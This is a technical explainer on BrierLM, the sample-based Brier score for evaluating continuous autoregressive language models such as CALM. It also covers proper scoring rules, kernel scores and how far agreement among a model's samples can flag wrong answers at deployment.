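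The constant Σ Q(x)² is also the highest expected Brier score a model can reach. It is the chance that two real continuations of the same context are identical, and it equals 1 only if the text is completely predictable. Nobody knows its value for natural language, so a Brier score of 0.2 on next-word prediction could come from a poor model or from one close to the best possible.

### Two samples in place of probabilities

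Both terms of the score are probabilities of events that one can observe by sampling. P(y) is the chance that a sample from the model equals the real outcome. Σ P(x)² is the collision rate, the chance that two independent samples are identical. Shao and colleagues therefore draw two samples, x₁ and x₂, and compute

I(x₁ = y) + I(x₂ = y) − I(x₁ = x₂)

where I(·) is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Averaged over many draws, this equals the Brier score exactly.

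Suppose a model gives three outcomes the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first occurs. The true score is 2 × 0.5 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.62. The estimator can take only three values.

| Result of the two draws | Estimate | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| At least one sample matches the outcome | 1 | 0.75 |
| Both samples are wrong and identical | −1 | 0.13 |
| Both samples are wrong and different | 0 | 0.12 |

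The average is 0.75 − 0.13 = 0.62, as it should be, but the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.70, which is larger than the score itself. In 99% of draws, a much more confident forecast of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 would produce a 1, so seeing a 1 hardly helps to tell the two forecasts apart, and one pair of samples carries almost no information about a single prediction. Over 10,000 predictions like this one, the standard deviation of the average falls to 0.007, which makes the method usable on a corpus, where the average describes the model as a whole.

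The estimator can't provide useful gradients for training CALM's head. A tiny change in the head's parameters usually doesn't change the decoded tokens or their matches, so the gradient is zero. The distances in the energy loss, by contrast, change smoothly with the parameters.

### From single tokens to BrierLM

CALM generates four tokens at a time, and a score for the first token of each chunk would ignore the other three. Shao and colleagues therefore define Brier-n, which treats a run of n tokens as a single outcome. A sample matches only if all n tokens are right, and two samples collide only if all n agree. Their benchmark metric combines four of these scores:

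BrierLM = 100 × (Brier-1 × Brier-2 × Brier-3 × Brier-4)^(1/4)

They took the geometric mean over lengths 1 to 4 from BLEU, a long-established metric for machine translation.

During evaluation, the model receives the real text up to some point. CALM's head then draws two vectors from the same hidden state, the decoder turns both into tokens, and the evaluator compares them with the real continuation and with each other. The same evaluation works for an ordinary model, with samples drawn from its softmax. For runs longer than one token, the model has to continue from its own sampled tokens, because the collision term would estimate a different quantity if the model received the real text again after each token.

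Shao and colleagues report the metric's components in a test that compares feeding the decoded tokens, the latent vector, or both back into the Transformer after each chunk. The table gives the scores multiplied by 100, for a 12-layer model after 50,000 training steps.

| Score | Tokens as input | Latent vector as input | Both as input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier-1 | 21.81 | 17.43 | 21.17 |
| Brier-2 | 6.88 | 5.04 | 6.49 |
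| Brier-3 | 2.59 | 1.74 | 2.44 |
| Brier-4 | 1.25 | 0.73 | 1.12 |
| BrierLM | 4.70 | 3.25 | 4.40 |

The scores fall steeply as runs get longer because exact matches become rare. In a plain average, Brier-1 would make up two thirds of the total for the token-input model and largely hide the scores for longer runs. Switching the input from tokens to the latent vector lowers Brier-1 by 20% but Brier-4 by 42%, so a next-token score alone would have understated how much the switch hurts performance.

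### Results for CALM and ordinary Transformers

The main comparison uses models trained on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and tested on WikiText-103, a benchmark made from Wikipedia articles. FLOPs, or floating-point operations, are the usual unit for compute. The CALM figures include the autoencoder's compute.

| Model | BrierLM | Parameters | Training FLOPs (10²⁰) | Generation FLOPs per token (10⁸) |
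|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-S | 6.05 | 281M | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| Transformer-M | 7.07 | 465M | 11.9 | 7.9 |
| Transformer-L | 8.98 | 849M | 22.5 | 15.0 |
| CALM-M | 5.72 | 371M | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| CALM-L | 6.58 | 735M | 7.7 | 4.6 |
| CALM-XL | 8.53 | 1.82B | 19.5 | 9.4 |

CALM-M scores about 5% lower than Transformer-S but uses 44% fewer operations in training and 34% fewer in generation. CALM-XL scores about 5% lower than Transformer-L and has more than twice as many parameters, but it uses 13% fewer operations in training and 37% fewer in generation.

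The CALM models use less compute than these Transformers but score slightly worse, so a fair comparison needs a Transformer that uses equal compute. Linear interpolation between Transformer-M and Transformer-L gives a score of about 8.44 at CALM-XL's training compute, barely below CALM-XL's 8.53, and about 7.47 at its generation compute. By this rough estimate, CALM-XL has a clear advantage in generation and almost none in training. CALM-L has a larger advantage in training, scoring 6.58 against about 6.26 for a Transformer interpolated between S and M.

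Chunk size, the number of tokens per vector, strongly affects CALM's score and compute. With one token per vector, CALM-L used more compute than an ordinary Transformer and scored lower, which shows how much harder it is to predict a vector than a token. Using two tokens nearly halved the compute for a small drop in BrierLM, and using four put the model above the Transformers' curve of BrierLM against compute. The score dropped further at eight tokens, and Shao and colleagues suspect that the model was too small for chunks that long. CALM also learns more slowly at first. CALM-XL began behind Transformer-M but narrowed its gap with Transformer-L as training continued.

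### Does BrierLM track perplexity?

To check whether BrierLM tracks perplexity, Shao and colleagues computed BrierLM and cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, for their ordinary Transformers throughout training. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, was −0.966. The Spearman correlation, which compares only the rankings, was −0.991. Both are negative because better models have higher BrierLM scores and lower cross-entropy.

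These figures show that BrierLM is a sensible measure of progress, but the test is easy. The points come from different stages of training, and a model improves so much between its early checkpoints and its last that almost any reasonable metric would rank them in nearly the same order. The correlations don't show how well BrierLM would agree with perplexity on two finished models of similar quality, which are harder to rank. They also can't cover CALM, which has no perplexity to compare with. The case for comparing CALM with Transformers on BrierLM rests instead on the theory that the Brier score depends only on the distribution over text, not on how a model represents it.

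BrierLM and perplexity can disagree because the Brier score is far less sensitive to differences between small probabilities. Suppose one model gave the real next word a 1% chance and another gave it 0.01%. Their Brier scores differ by only about 0.02 if the rest of their predictions are equally concentrated, while their logarithmic scores differ by 4.6.

Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, give an example with 100 possible labels. The target distribution puts 0.901 on one label and 0.001 on each of the other 99. A forecast that matches this distribution has an expected Brier score of 0.8119, while one that puts all the probability on the most likely label has an expected score of 0.8020. Their expected logarithmic scores are −0.7778 and minus infinity. Critics of the logarithmic score regard this sensitivity as a fault, since a single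 misjudged rare event can dominate the result. But a benchmark built on the Brier score mostly measures how well a model handles likely continuations, not the many unlikely ones.

Neither CALM nor the Transformers were trained on the Brier score. Imperfect models trained on different scores tend to make different kinds of errors, so a 5% gap on BrierLM may not mean a similar gap on other measures.

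### Is BrierLM strictly proper?

Shao and colleagues describe BrierLM as strictly proper. Each Brier-n is strictly proper for runs of n tokens, meaning that its average is highest only when the model's distribution over such runs matches the true one in every context. The true distribution therefore maximizes all four Brier-n scores at once. If all four are positive, their geometric mean rises with each of them, so on an unlimited corpus no model can score higher than the true distribution.

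Overconfident models can get negative scores, which can make the geometric mean misleading or undefined. For example, a model that always outputs its top choice produces two identical samples, so its Brier-n is twice its accuracy minus 1. If it gets 40% of single tokens right, 25% of pairs, 15% of triples and 10% of runs of four, its scores are −0.2, −0.5, −0.7 and −0.8. The product of these four negative numbers is positive, and the formula gives a BrierLM of about 49, far above any result in the table. A model that always produced the same wrong text would score 100. With one or three negative scores, the product is negative and has no real fourth root.

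An evaluator can avoid this by counting negative scores as zero, but the formula alone does not guarantee that honest predictions score best. The score of 0 that Shao and colleagues report for training with an energy exponent of 2 could be a true zero, from samples that match neither the text nor each other, or a negative value set to zero.

The geometric mean of noisy estimates is also too low on average, even though the two-sample estimate of each Brier-n is right on average. If the estimate of Brier-4 were equally likely to be half or one and a half times its true value, and the other three scores were exact, BrierLM would average 2.6% too low. This bias hardly matters on a large corpus. With 100,000 independent positions, chance variation in a Brier-4 of 1.25 would be about 3% of its value, and the resulting bias would be under 0.01%. The chance variation is more of a concern, because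 Brier-4 is the noisiest of the four scores in relative terms and the same percentage error in any of them moves BrierLM by the same amount.

Unlike a scoring rule, which scores each outcome and then averages the scores, BrierLM averages first and then multiplies the averages, so it has no meaningful value for a single chunk. A single chunk does have a Brier-n score, but an estimate of it from only two samples is always −1, 0 or 1.

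Runs of four tokens are in principle long enough to assess the main CALM models. If a model has the right distribution for the next four tokens after every possible context, it has the right distribution for whole documents, because documents consist of such runs. This argument fails for models with eight tokens per chunk. The first and last tokens of a chunk never fall within the same run of four, so a model could combine beginnings and endings that don't belong together without lowering its score. BrierLM is therefore at best proper, but not strictly proper, for these models.

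BrierLM doesn't measure how errors build up when a model continues from its own output, because every prediction starts from real text. Perplexity has the same limitation. Exact matching also ignores meaning, so "in the early 1900s" and "at the start of the 1900s" count as different outcomes, just as two contradictory dates would. The score also depends on the tokenizer, because longer tokens make each run cover more text, and matches become rarer. The models in the main comparison all use the Llama 3 tokenizer, so their scores can be compared fairly with each other, but not with those of a model that has a different vocabulary.

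### Brier scores as training losses

Before CALM, the same group had used the Brier score to train ordinary language models. The obstacle at the time was that the score depends on the probability of every possible outcome. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^T possible texts of length T, so nobody can compute the sum over all of them. The logarithmic score has no such sum. Shao and colleagues solved the problem in 2024 by applying the score to each token separately and adding up the results:

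loss = −Σₜ [ 2p(xₜ | x₍<t₎) − Σᵥ p(v | x₍<t₎)² ]

Here xₜ is the real token at position t, x₍<t₎ is the text before it, and v runs over the vocabulary. An ordinary model already computes all of these probabilities, so the loss can be computed exactly without sampling. A model that minimizes this loss has the right probabilities for every next token, and multiplying the probabilities of a text's tokens gives the right probability for the whole text.

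They also tried the spherical score, p(y)/‖p‖, which divides the probability of the actual outcome by the length of the probability vector. It is also strictly proper. For the three-outcome forecast above, it gives 0.5/√0.38, or about 0.81.

Developers often use label smoothing, which trains a model to keep a little probability on every token so that it does not become overconfident. The Brier and spherical scores barely penalize a model for failing to do this because they are not very sensitive to small probabilities, as the 100-label example shows. Shao and colleagues restored the incentive by adding a logarithmic penalty on any token whose probability falls below the smoothing level.

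They tested the losses on translation and summarization, training smaller models from scratch and fine-tuning LLaMA models of 7 and 13 billion parameters on 52,000 instruction-response examples. Replacing the usual loss without changing other settings substantially improved the generated text. The translation and summarization metrics compare the output with reference texts, so the gains are not evidence that the models' probabilities became more accurate.

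More recent work uses the Brier score in continuous models that still compute token probabilities. *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision*, published in November 2026, presents Token Identity Brier Flow (TIBF), which generates text by gradually turning noise into token embeddings. At each step, the network assigns every token a probability for each position. It then averages the token embeddings, weighted by those probabilities, and moves the noisy vector towards the average. An obvious way to train such a model is to penalize the squared distance between the average and the real token's embedding.

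However, different probabilities can produce the same average. In the paper's example, two predictions both average to the zero vector, so they have the same squared error of 1. But half the Brier loss, which is half the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the real outcome, is 0.27 for one and 0.57 for the other. Four embeddings at the corners of a square centred on zero reproduce these figures if the real token is the first corner. One prediction gives the corners, in order, probabilities of 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other gives 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4. Both average to zero because opposite corners have equal probabilities and cancel.

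Different token probabilities can give the same average embedding vector whenever the vocabulary size exceeds the number of embedding dimensions by more than one. One of the TIBF models has 50,257 tokens and 768 dimensions, so there are at least 49,488 independent ways to change the probabilities without changing the average vector. TIBF avoids this problem by applying the Brier score directly to the token probabilities. It also keeps the embeddings fixed, because a model that can change them may lower its loss by changing the prediction task instead of improving its predictions.

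The experiments took pretrained models for the OpenWebText and LM1B corpora and trained them on about 614 million more tokens with different losses. The evaluation used two kinds of perplexity. Generative perplexity measures how predictable a model's output is to another language model, here GPT-2 large. Dataset perplexity measures how well the model predicts real text, although the researchers could compute only an upper bound for these models. The table compares the losses with embeddings fixed. Its values are averages over three runs, and lower is better.

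| Loss | OpenWebText, generative | OpenWebText, dataset bound | LM1B, generative | LM1B, dataset bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 34.87 | 41.62 | 80.08 | 55.45 |
| Squared error on vectors | 43.71 | 40.41 | 83.63 | 54.38 |
| Cross-entropy | 53.59 | 38.39 | 89.87 | 46.36 |

The two measures rank the losses in opposite orders on both corpora. Computing dataset perplexity a second way, with one of the model's inputs held fixed, put Brier training slightly ahead on OpenWebText (27.22 against 27.28 for squared error) and cross-entropy ahead on LM1B.

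Generative perplexity alone is an unreliable measure of text quality, because a model can lower it by repeating safe phrases. *Generative Frontiers* (2026), a study of how to evaluate diffusion language models, splits the divergence between a model's output and a reference distribution into two components, one corresponding to generative perplexity and the other to entropy, or how varied the output is. It recommends reporting generative perplexity together with the entropy of individual tokens. Brier training may therefore have produced better text, less varied text or some of both. It did not improve the likelihood bound, the measure closest to the perplexity of an ordinary model.

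### Who uses BrierLM

Shao and colleagues proposed BrierLM for any model that can be sampled, and particularly for diffusion language models, where often only a bound on the likelihood can be computed. Other groups don't seem to have adopted it. The TIBF experiments use the two perplexities, even though the paper cites CALM. *K-Forcing* (2026), which trains a model to generate several tokens jointly, reports the negative log-likelihood at each position. Nobody seems to have published a critique of BrierLM either, so the evidence for it comes from the group that designed it, on models of at most 1.82 billion parameters.

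Such a metric is still needed. *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey, notes that some techniques applied during generation improve a diffusion model's text without changing its likelihood bound, and recommends reporting sample quality and generation cost alongside likelihood. BrierLM could detect these improvements because it scores the model's samples.

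## What can be computed at deployment, when there is no reference answer?

When a user asks CALM a question, there is no real text to score the answer against, but a monitor can compute a score using the model's own samples in its place. Scoring the model's whole distribution in a context this way measures how uncertain the model is there, while scoring the one output the user received measures how typical that output is of the model.

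### Scoring a model against its own samples

S(P, Q) is the average score of a prediction P when outcomes follow Q. The model's self-score, S(P, P), is the average score it would get if outcomes also followed P, meaning its predictions were exactly right. The negative of the self-score is the generalized entropy, an uncertainty measure that is large when the model's samples disagree. Waghmare and Ziegel define an entropy this way for every scoring rule, but without the sign change because they treat scores as penalties.

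For the Brier score, averaging 2P(y) − Σ P(x)² over outcomes y drawn from P gives

S(P, P) = 2 Σ P(x)² − Σ P(x)² = Σ P(x)²

which is the collision rate. For the energy score with α = 1, the outcome becomes one more independent sample from the model, so all the distances have the same average:

S(P, P) = E‖x′ − x″‖ − 2 E‖x′ − x″‖ = −E‖x′ − x″‖

This is minus the mean distance between two samples. The same construction with the logarithmic score gives Σ P(x) log P(x), which is minus the Shannon entropy that monitors compute for each token in ordinary models.

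Both sample-based versions are easy to estimate. Eight samples form 28 pairs, and a monitor can compute either the share of pairs whose two samples are identical or the average distance between the two samples in a pair. CALM's training loss already contains that average distance as its spread term.

The other approach is to score the emitted output x₀ as if it were the real outcome. The resulting typicality score is

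Brier: S(P, x₀) = 2P(x₀) − Σ P(x)²

Energy: S(P, x₀) = E‖x′ − x″‖ − 2 E‖x − x₀‖

The score of the model's own output, x₀, is high when the model, sampled repeatedly, often produces the same output or vectors close to it. With the logarithmic score, this is log P(x₀), the generation log-probability that monitors of ordinary language models use.

If a model gives three outcomes the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their typicality scores under the Brier rule are 0.62, 0.22 and 0.02. The model emits the outcomes with those same probabilities, so the average score is 0.31 + 0.066 + 0.004 = 0.38, which is the collision rate, the self-score under this rule. Under any scoring rule, the typicality score averages to the self-score, because S(P, P) is defined as the average of S(P, x₀) over outputs x₀ drawn from P. The typicality score also adds information about the particular output.

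To estimate it, a monitor has to compare the output with fresh samples and exclude the output itself, which would always match. The equality also requires the output to be an ordinary draw from P. This isn't the case when a decoding method favours repeated samples, because its outputs are more typical than average.

### The gap between the self-score and the true score

For the Brier score, the expected true score is 2 Σ P(x)Q(x) − Σ P(x)². Subtracting the self-score leaves

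S(P, Q) − S(P, P) = 2 Σ P(x)(Q(x) − P(x))

The chance that a sample from the model matches the real outcome is Σ P(x)Q(x), and the chance that two samples from the model match each other is Σ P(x)². The gap is twice the difference between them. The energy score has a gap of the same form, 2(E‖x − x′‖ − E‖x − y‖), where the first term is the average distance between two samples and the second is the average distance from a sample to the real outcome. A monitor can estimate the term that involves only the model's samples, but the other term requires real outcomes.

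The gap is zero if P = Q. The table shows the gap for other predictions in the earlier example, where "yes" follows a context 70% of the time.

| Probability given to "yes" | Self-score (collision rate) | Expected true score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.26 | −0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.7 (the truth) | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.50 | −0.32 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.40 | −0.60 |

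The self-score keeps rising as the model becomes more confident, while the true score falls once the model's confidence passes 0.7. A model that swaps the two probabilities, putting 0.3 on "yes" instead of 0.7, has the same collision rate as a perfect model, because the collision rate does not depend on which answer is more likely.

Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, derive the gap for any proper score with two outcomes. For the Brier score as written here, with true probability q and predicted probability p, the gap is 2(q − p)(2p − 1). It is zero at p = 0.5 whatever q is, because a model that says 50% gets the same score for either outcome. Its self-score is therefore accurate even when its prediction is poor, which Gollakota and colleagues call a blind spot.

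The most troublesome case for a monitor is a confident error. Suppose a question has one right answer, and the model gives a probability of 0.95 to a wrong answer and 0.05 to the right one. The collision rate is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, which looks reassuring. The true score is 2 × 0.05 − 0.905 = −0.805, close to the minimum of −1. The typicality score of the wrong answer is 2 × 0.95 − 0.905 = 0.995, close to the maximum of 1. When the model emits the right answer, as it does one time in twenty, the typicality score is −0.805. A monitor that relied on typicality would therefore flag the right answer and pass the wrong one.

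A second model that puts 0.95 on the right answer and 0.05 on the wrong one also has a collision rate of 0.905, but its true score is 0.995. Eight samples from either model would all be that model's more likely answer about two times in three. No statistic that depends only on how much the samples agree can distinguish the two models, however many samples the monitor draws.

### What strict propriety leaves open

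Training with a strictly proper score would close the gap if it reached the optimum, where P equals Q in every context. A real model falls short of this, and how far short can vary greatly between contexts. The loss averages over the training text, so a model can achieve a low loss while being badly wrong about a subject the text rarely mentions.

A perfect model of text could still give false answers, because Q is the distribution of what people write. If most documents repeat a misconception, a model with P = Q will repeat it with high confidence. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024) similarly note in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* that low uncertainty does not guarantee factual correctness, particularly when the training data are consistent but inaccurate. But they regard uncertainty estimates as a reliable indicator of errors at present. That is an empirical claim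 about how often models spread their probability across several answers when they lack the right one, and it doesn't follow from the theory of scoring rules.

For the logarithmic score, researchers have measured the average gap directly. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) gives a worst-case bound on the difference between a model's entropy and its cross-entropy on real text. The bound grows roughly as the length of the text to the power 1.5, so in theory, even a model very close to the truth could have an entropy far from its actual score on a long passage. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, tested whether this happens. They gave about 18 base models, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters, the opening of a Wikipedia passage, a story or a programming solution. They compared the entropy of the models'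 continuations with the models' log loss on the human continuations.

The models' entropy was higher than their log loss, and the difference grew as the text got longer, so their self-scores were too pessimistic. Human text stays about equally predictable throughout, but a model that generates an unusual token has to continue from it, and its later predictions become more scattered. Larger models were hardly better on prose. The error scaled as model size to the power of about −0.05, so halving it would take a model about a million times larger. For code the exponent was about −0.3, so a model about ten times larger would halve it.

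Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, lowered the entropy and raised the log loss. In the largest models, the entropy became too low, which made their self-scores too optimistic. Post-training can therefore change the sign of the gap between entropy and log loss, so a threshold set on a base model may not suit the tuned version. Nobody seems to have measured this for CALM, but its training also scores each chunk after real text, so the same drift is likely in long outputs.

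Past references can help correct the average gap. If a model's 90% predictions come true only 70% of the time, a monitor with enough labelled examples can learn to discount them. For yes-or-no predictions, Gollakota and colleagues train a second model to predict the first model's loss and analyse when it can do better than the first model's own generalized entropy. A loss predictor that sees only the prediction can do better only if the first model is miscalibrated. One that also sees the input can do better only if the first model is miscalibrated on some identifiable group of inputs. The converse also holds, except for errors near the blind spot at 50%.

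This means that one could also improve the original model with whatever a loss predictor adds. A monitor for CALM might therefore have an advantage over sample agreement if it used labelled data about the kinds of question on which the model is overconfident, or information the model lacked. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a hospital that combines an X-ray model's output with a doctor's observations.

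### Kernel scores

The Brier and energy scores have such similar self-scores and gaps because both are kernel scores. A kernel k(x, y) is a function that measures how similar two outcomes are. With higher scores counting as better, the kernel score is

S(P, y) = 2 E k(x, y) − E k(x′, x″)

where x, x′ and x″ are independent samples from P. If k is 1 for identical outcomes and 0 otherwise, this is the Brier score. If k is minus the distance between two vectors, it is the energy score. The self-score is E k(x′, x″), the average similarity between samples, and the gap is 2(E k(x, y) − E k(x, x′)).

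Gruber and Buettner (2024), in *A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models*, require the similarity function to be a positive semi-definite kernel, meaning the weighted sum Σᵢⱼ aᵢaⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) is never negative. Negative distance fails this test because two points a distance d apart, each with weight 1, give −2d. Waghmare and Ziegel use a weaker condition that applies only to weights adding up to zero, and this covers the energy score.

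The theory is useful for monitoring because it allows other choices of kernel. One could convert whole answers into embeddings, vectors that represent their meaning, and use the similarity between embeddings as k, so that two paraphrases would count as nearly the same answer. Gruber and Buettner call the negative of the average similarity the predictive kernel entropy, and tested it as a signal of wrong answers on question-answering datasets. A better kernel can stop harmless differences in wording from looking like uncertainty, but it can't reveal a false claim that all the samples share, because any sensible kernel will give those samples a high similarity.

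### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Statisticians distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Gruber (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores*, describes aleatoric uncertainty as the randomness that remains even with perfect knowledge, as in the roll of a fair die. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model can reduce it. Gruber illustrates the difference with Ronald Fisher's remark that not knowing the probabilities of events is quite different from knowing them to be equal.

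Language has both kinds of uncertainty. "My favourite colour is" has many reasonable continuations, and no amount of training would let a model predict which one comes next. "The capital of Burkina Faso is" has one correct continuation, so a model that spreads its probability over five cities lacks knowledge. Samples from the model could disagree equally in both cases.

A proper score makes the distinction precise. Kotelevskii and Panov (2024), in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, split a model's expected loss into the loss that even the true distribution would incur, called the Bayes risk, and the excess caused by predicting something else. For the Brier score, this is the decomposition given earlier, written as a loss by subtracting the score from 1:

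1 − S(P, Q) = [1 − Σ Q(x)²] + Σ (P(x) − Q(x))²

The left side is the total uncertainty, the term in square brackets is the aleatoric part, and the squared error is the epistemic part. For the energy score, the aleatoric part is the mean distance between two real outcomes, and the epistemic part is the energy distance between P and Q.

Both parts depend on the unknown Q. With a single model, the obvious substitute for Q is P itself, but Kotelevskii and Panov show that this makes the epistemic part exactly zero. In the confident error above, Q puts all its probability on the right answer, so the aleatoric part is 0 and the epistemic part is 0.95² + 0.95² = 1.805. Estimated from the model's own samples, the uncertainty is 1 − 0.905 = 0.095, all of it aleatoric. This estimate is far too small, and the true uncertainty is all epistemic.

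Drawing more samples from the same model doesn't help, because they only improve the estimate of P. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, instead use a distribution over models, in practice usually an ensemble of separately trained models. The total uncertainty is the generalized entropy of the ensemble's averaged prediction. The aleatoric part is the average generalized entropy of the members, and the epistemic part is the difference. This difference is never negative, because the averaged prediction is at least as uncertain as the members are on average.

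Suppose one model gives two answers the probabilities 0.95 and 0.05, and another gives them 0.05 and 0.95. Each model has a collision rate of 0.905, so the aleatoric part is 0.095. Their average gives each answer a probability of 0.5, so the total is 0.5 and the epistemic part is 0.405. Samples are enough to estimate the epistemic part, which is the collision rate within each model minus the collision rate when each sample comes from a randomly chosen model. Gruber and Buettner give similar estimators for any kernel score, but they note that training an ensemble of large generative models is often not feasible.

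Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression Using Proper Scoring Rules*, apply the same decomposition to continuous outcomes, including under the CRPS, the one-dimensional relative of the energy score. They found that the two parts are not independent in practice. When they increased the noise that each ensemble member predicted but kept the disagreement between the members' means fixed, most of the CRPS-based epistemic measures fell. These measures give the same disagreement less weight when every member predicts a wide range of outcomes.

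An ensemble can also agree on a mistake. If both models had put 0.95 on the same wrong answer, the epistemic estimate would have been zero again, and models trained on the same text are likely to share many errors. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) points out that disagreement between models can be low even when their predictions are arbitrarily inaccurate. Wizgall and colleagues tested 17 methods on tabular data whose outcomes they had generated themselves, so they knew the correct uncertainty. Most methods tracked the spread of plausible predictions more closely than the actual risk, which also includes the model's systematic errors. They add that there is no universally accepted definition of the two kinds of uncertainty, so estimates from different methods may not measure the same thing.

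For CALM, low agreement between samples may mean that the question has many good answers or that the model lacks knowledge. High agreement doesn't rule out ignorance, whether it is limited to one model or shared by several.

### Using only the most likely answer

Other proper scores lead to other uncertainty measures. Hofman and colleagues show that, for choosing which predictions to withhold, the uncertainty measure should come from the same loss used to evaluate the predictions. If a user only cares whether an answer is right, that loss is the zero-one score, or ordinary accuracy, and its self-score is the probability of the most likely outcome.

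Aichberger and colleagues apply this to language models. Their uncertainty measure is 1 minus the probability of the most likely answer, which they approximate by choosing the top token at each step and adding up the log-probabilities. Like most work on language models, theirs does not estimate the epistemic part, because that would require many models. The method had an average AUROC of 0.721 on three question-answering datasets, compared with 0.707 for the best entropy method they compared. The lead is small, but the method needs much less computation because it generates one answer instead of ten.

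CALM can't use this shortcut because it has no token probabilities to add up. It can estimate the probability of the most likely answer from the share of samples that give the most common answer. With few samples, this estimate is too high. If eight samples are all different, the share is one eighth, even if each answer had a probability of one in a million. The collision estimate for those samples is 0, and it is right on average.

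If m is the probability of the most likely answer, the collision rate lies between m² and m. A collision rate of 0.905 implies that m is between 0.905 and 0.951, so for confident predictions it matters little which of the two is used. At a collision rate of 0.25, m could be between 0.25 and 0.5. Aichberger and colleagues also describe a version that groups answers by meaning before finding the most likely group. That version suits CALM better, because it needs several samples anyway and a separate model can do the grouping.

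### Distances and matches in CALM

A monitor for CALM can measure the distance between sampled latent vectors before decoding, or check whether the samples' tokens match after decoding. The two methods have different weaknesses.

Latent distances have a noise floor. Even two samples that decode to the same chunk lie about 4.8 apart, because the head learns to reproduce the spread of vectors that the autoencoder produces for each chunk. If each of the 128 latent dimensions had a variance of 1 across chunks, two unrelated chunks would lie about √(2 × 128) = 16 apart. Both distances are calculations under simple assumptions, and Shao and colleagues do not report measured distances.

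Under the same assumptions, the mean distance between samples would range from 4.8, when the model always produces the same chunk, to 16, when it never repeats one. With a collision rate of 0.5, it would be 10.4. A mean distance of 5 would thus indicate near certainty, even though it is well above zero. Confident errors would again go undetected. If the head always produced the vector cloud of one wrong chunk, its self-score would be −4.8, the same as for the right chunk, but its expected true score would be 4.8 − 2 × 16 = −27.2.

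The mean distance adds information beyond the collision rate only if similar chunks have nearby vectors. If all different chunks were equally far apart, it would be a rescaled collision rate. Similar chunks may have nearby vectors, because Shao and colleagues hid 15% of the input tokens while training the autoencoder, so it had to infer them from the rest of the chunk. But the autoencoder is trained to recover exact tokens, so closeness in its latent space probably reflects shared wording more than shared meaning. "Born in May 1912" and "born in May 1921" could be close even though they contradict each other, while two paraphrases with no words in common could be far apart.

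Subtracting 4.8 from every distance would remove the floor only approximately, because the encoder computes a separate standard deviation for each chunk and dimension. A more exact method would be to decode each sample, encode the resulting tokens again, and compare the centres of the clouds, so that identical chunks are at distance zero. Another option is a Gaussian kernel, k = exp(−‖x − y‖²/λ), which Waghmare and Ziegel list among the standard kernel scores. With λ = 100, two typical samples of the same chunk would have a similarity of about 0.79, and two unrelated chunks about 0.08. But the right λ depends on the autoencoder, as does any threshold on plain distance.

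Exact matching after decoding has no noise floor and doesn't depend on the latent scale, but like BrierLM, it counts paraphrases as disagreement. CALM's fixed chunks make this worse because one extra word near the start of an answer can shift the later tokens into different groups of four, so two answers with the same ending may have no chunks in common.

### Uncertainty about a chunk and about an answer

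A monitor can measure uncertainty about either the next chunk or a whole answer by comparing samples. For the next chunk, it keeps the text so far fixed and runs the head several times on the same hidden state. This takes little compute and shows where in an answer the model was uncertain. For a whole answer, it has to generate several complete answers from the question, running the Transformer each time.

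Comparing samples of each chunk takes less compute than comparing complete answers, but it can miss an error that the model made earlier. Suppose the model could name either of two treaties in response to a question, names the wrong one in the first chunk, and then describes that treaty accurately. The samples will disagree in the first chunk, where the difference may look like a choice of phrasing, and agree in every later chunk because the text already names the treaty. Complete answers generated from the question would show the disagreement, because some would describe one treaty and some the other.

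For the logarithmic score, the entropy of a complete answer is the sum of the entropies at each step, averaged over the answers the model might generate. Collision rates and distances do not add up this way. If every chunk had a collision rate of 0.9 in every context, two complete answers of ten chunks would match exactly with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and two answers of a hundred chunks with probability about 0.00003. Exact matching therefore makes the model look almost completely uncertain about long answers, even when it is fairly sure of each step. Differences in match probability between answers of different lengths mostly reflect length.

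For answers longer than a few words, a monitor must compare them in a way that doesn't depend on wording or length, such as with a kernel on embeddings or by grouping them by meaning. These methods treat CALM like any other text generator, so they don't use its latent vectors or its lightweight head. The per-chunk measures use both, but they measure uncertainty about the next four tokens. That uncertainty can be high when the answer is certain and low when it is wrong.

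## Does the spread of samples predict which outputs are wrong?

Agreement among samples can reveal errors only if a model's answers tend to vary more when it is wrong, and only experiments can show whether they do.

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether a continuous autoregressive language model's samples disagree more on the outputs that are wrong. Shao and colleagues use CALM's samples only to compare whole models, and Ma and colleagues judge SLED by the quality of its speech.

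The nearest experiment on CALM itself is in *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (Du and Ma, 2026), which measures how often a simple linear map chooses the same token as a model's decoder. The map and the decoder agreed on about 96% to 97% of tokens for two text-diffusion models. For the released CALM-M model, agreement differed widely between vectors supplied to the decoder and vectors that the model had generated. Because the experiment measures agreement with the decoder's choices, which Du and Ma distinguish from truth, it can't show whether CALM's errors can be predicted.

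The evidence therefore has to come from other generators, and only methods that work without token probabilities carry over to CALM.

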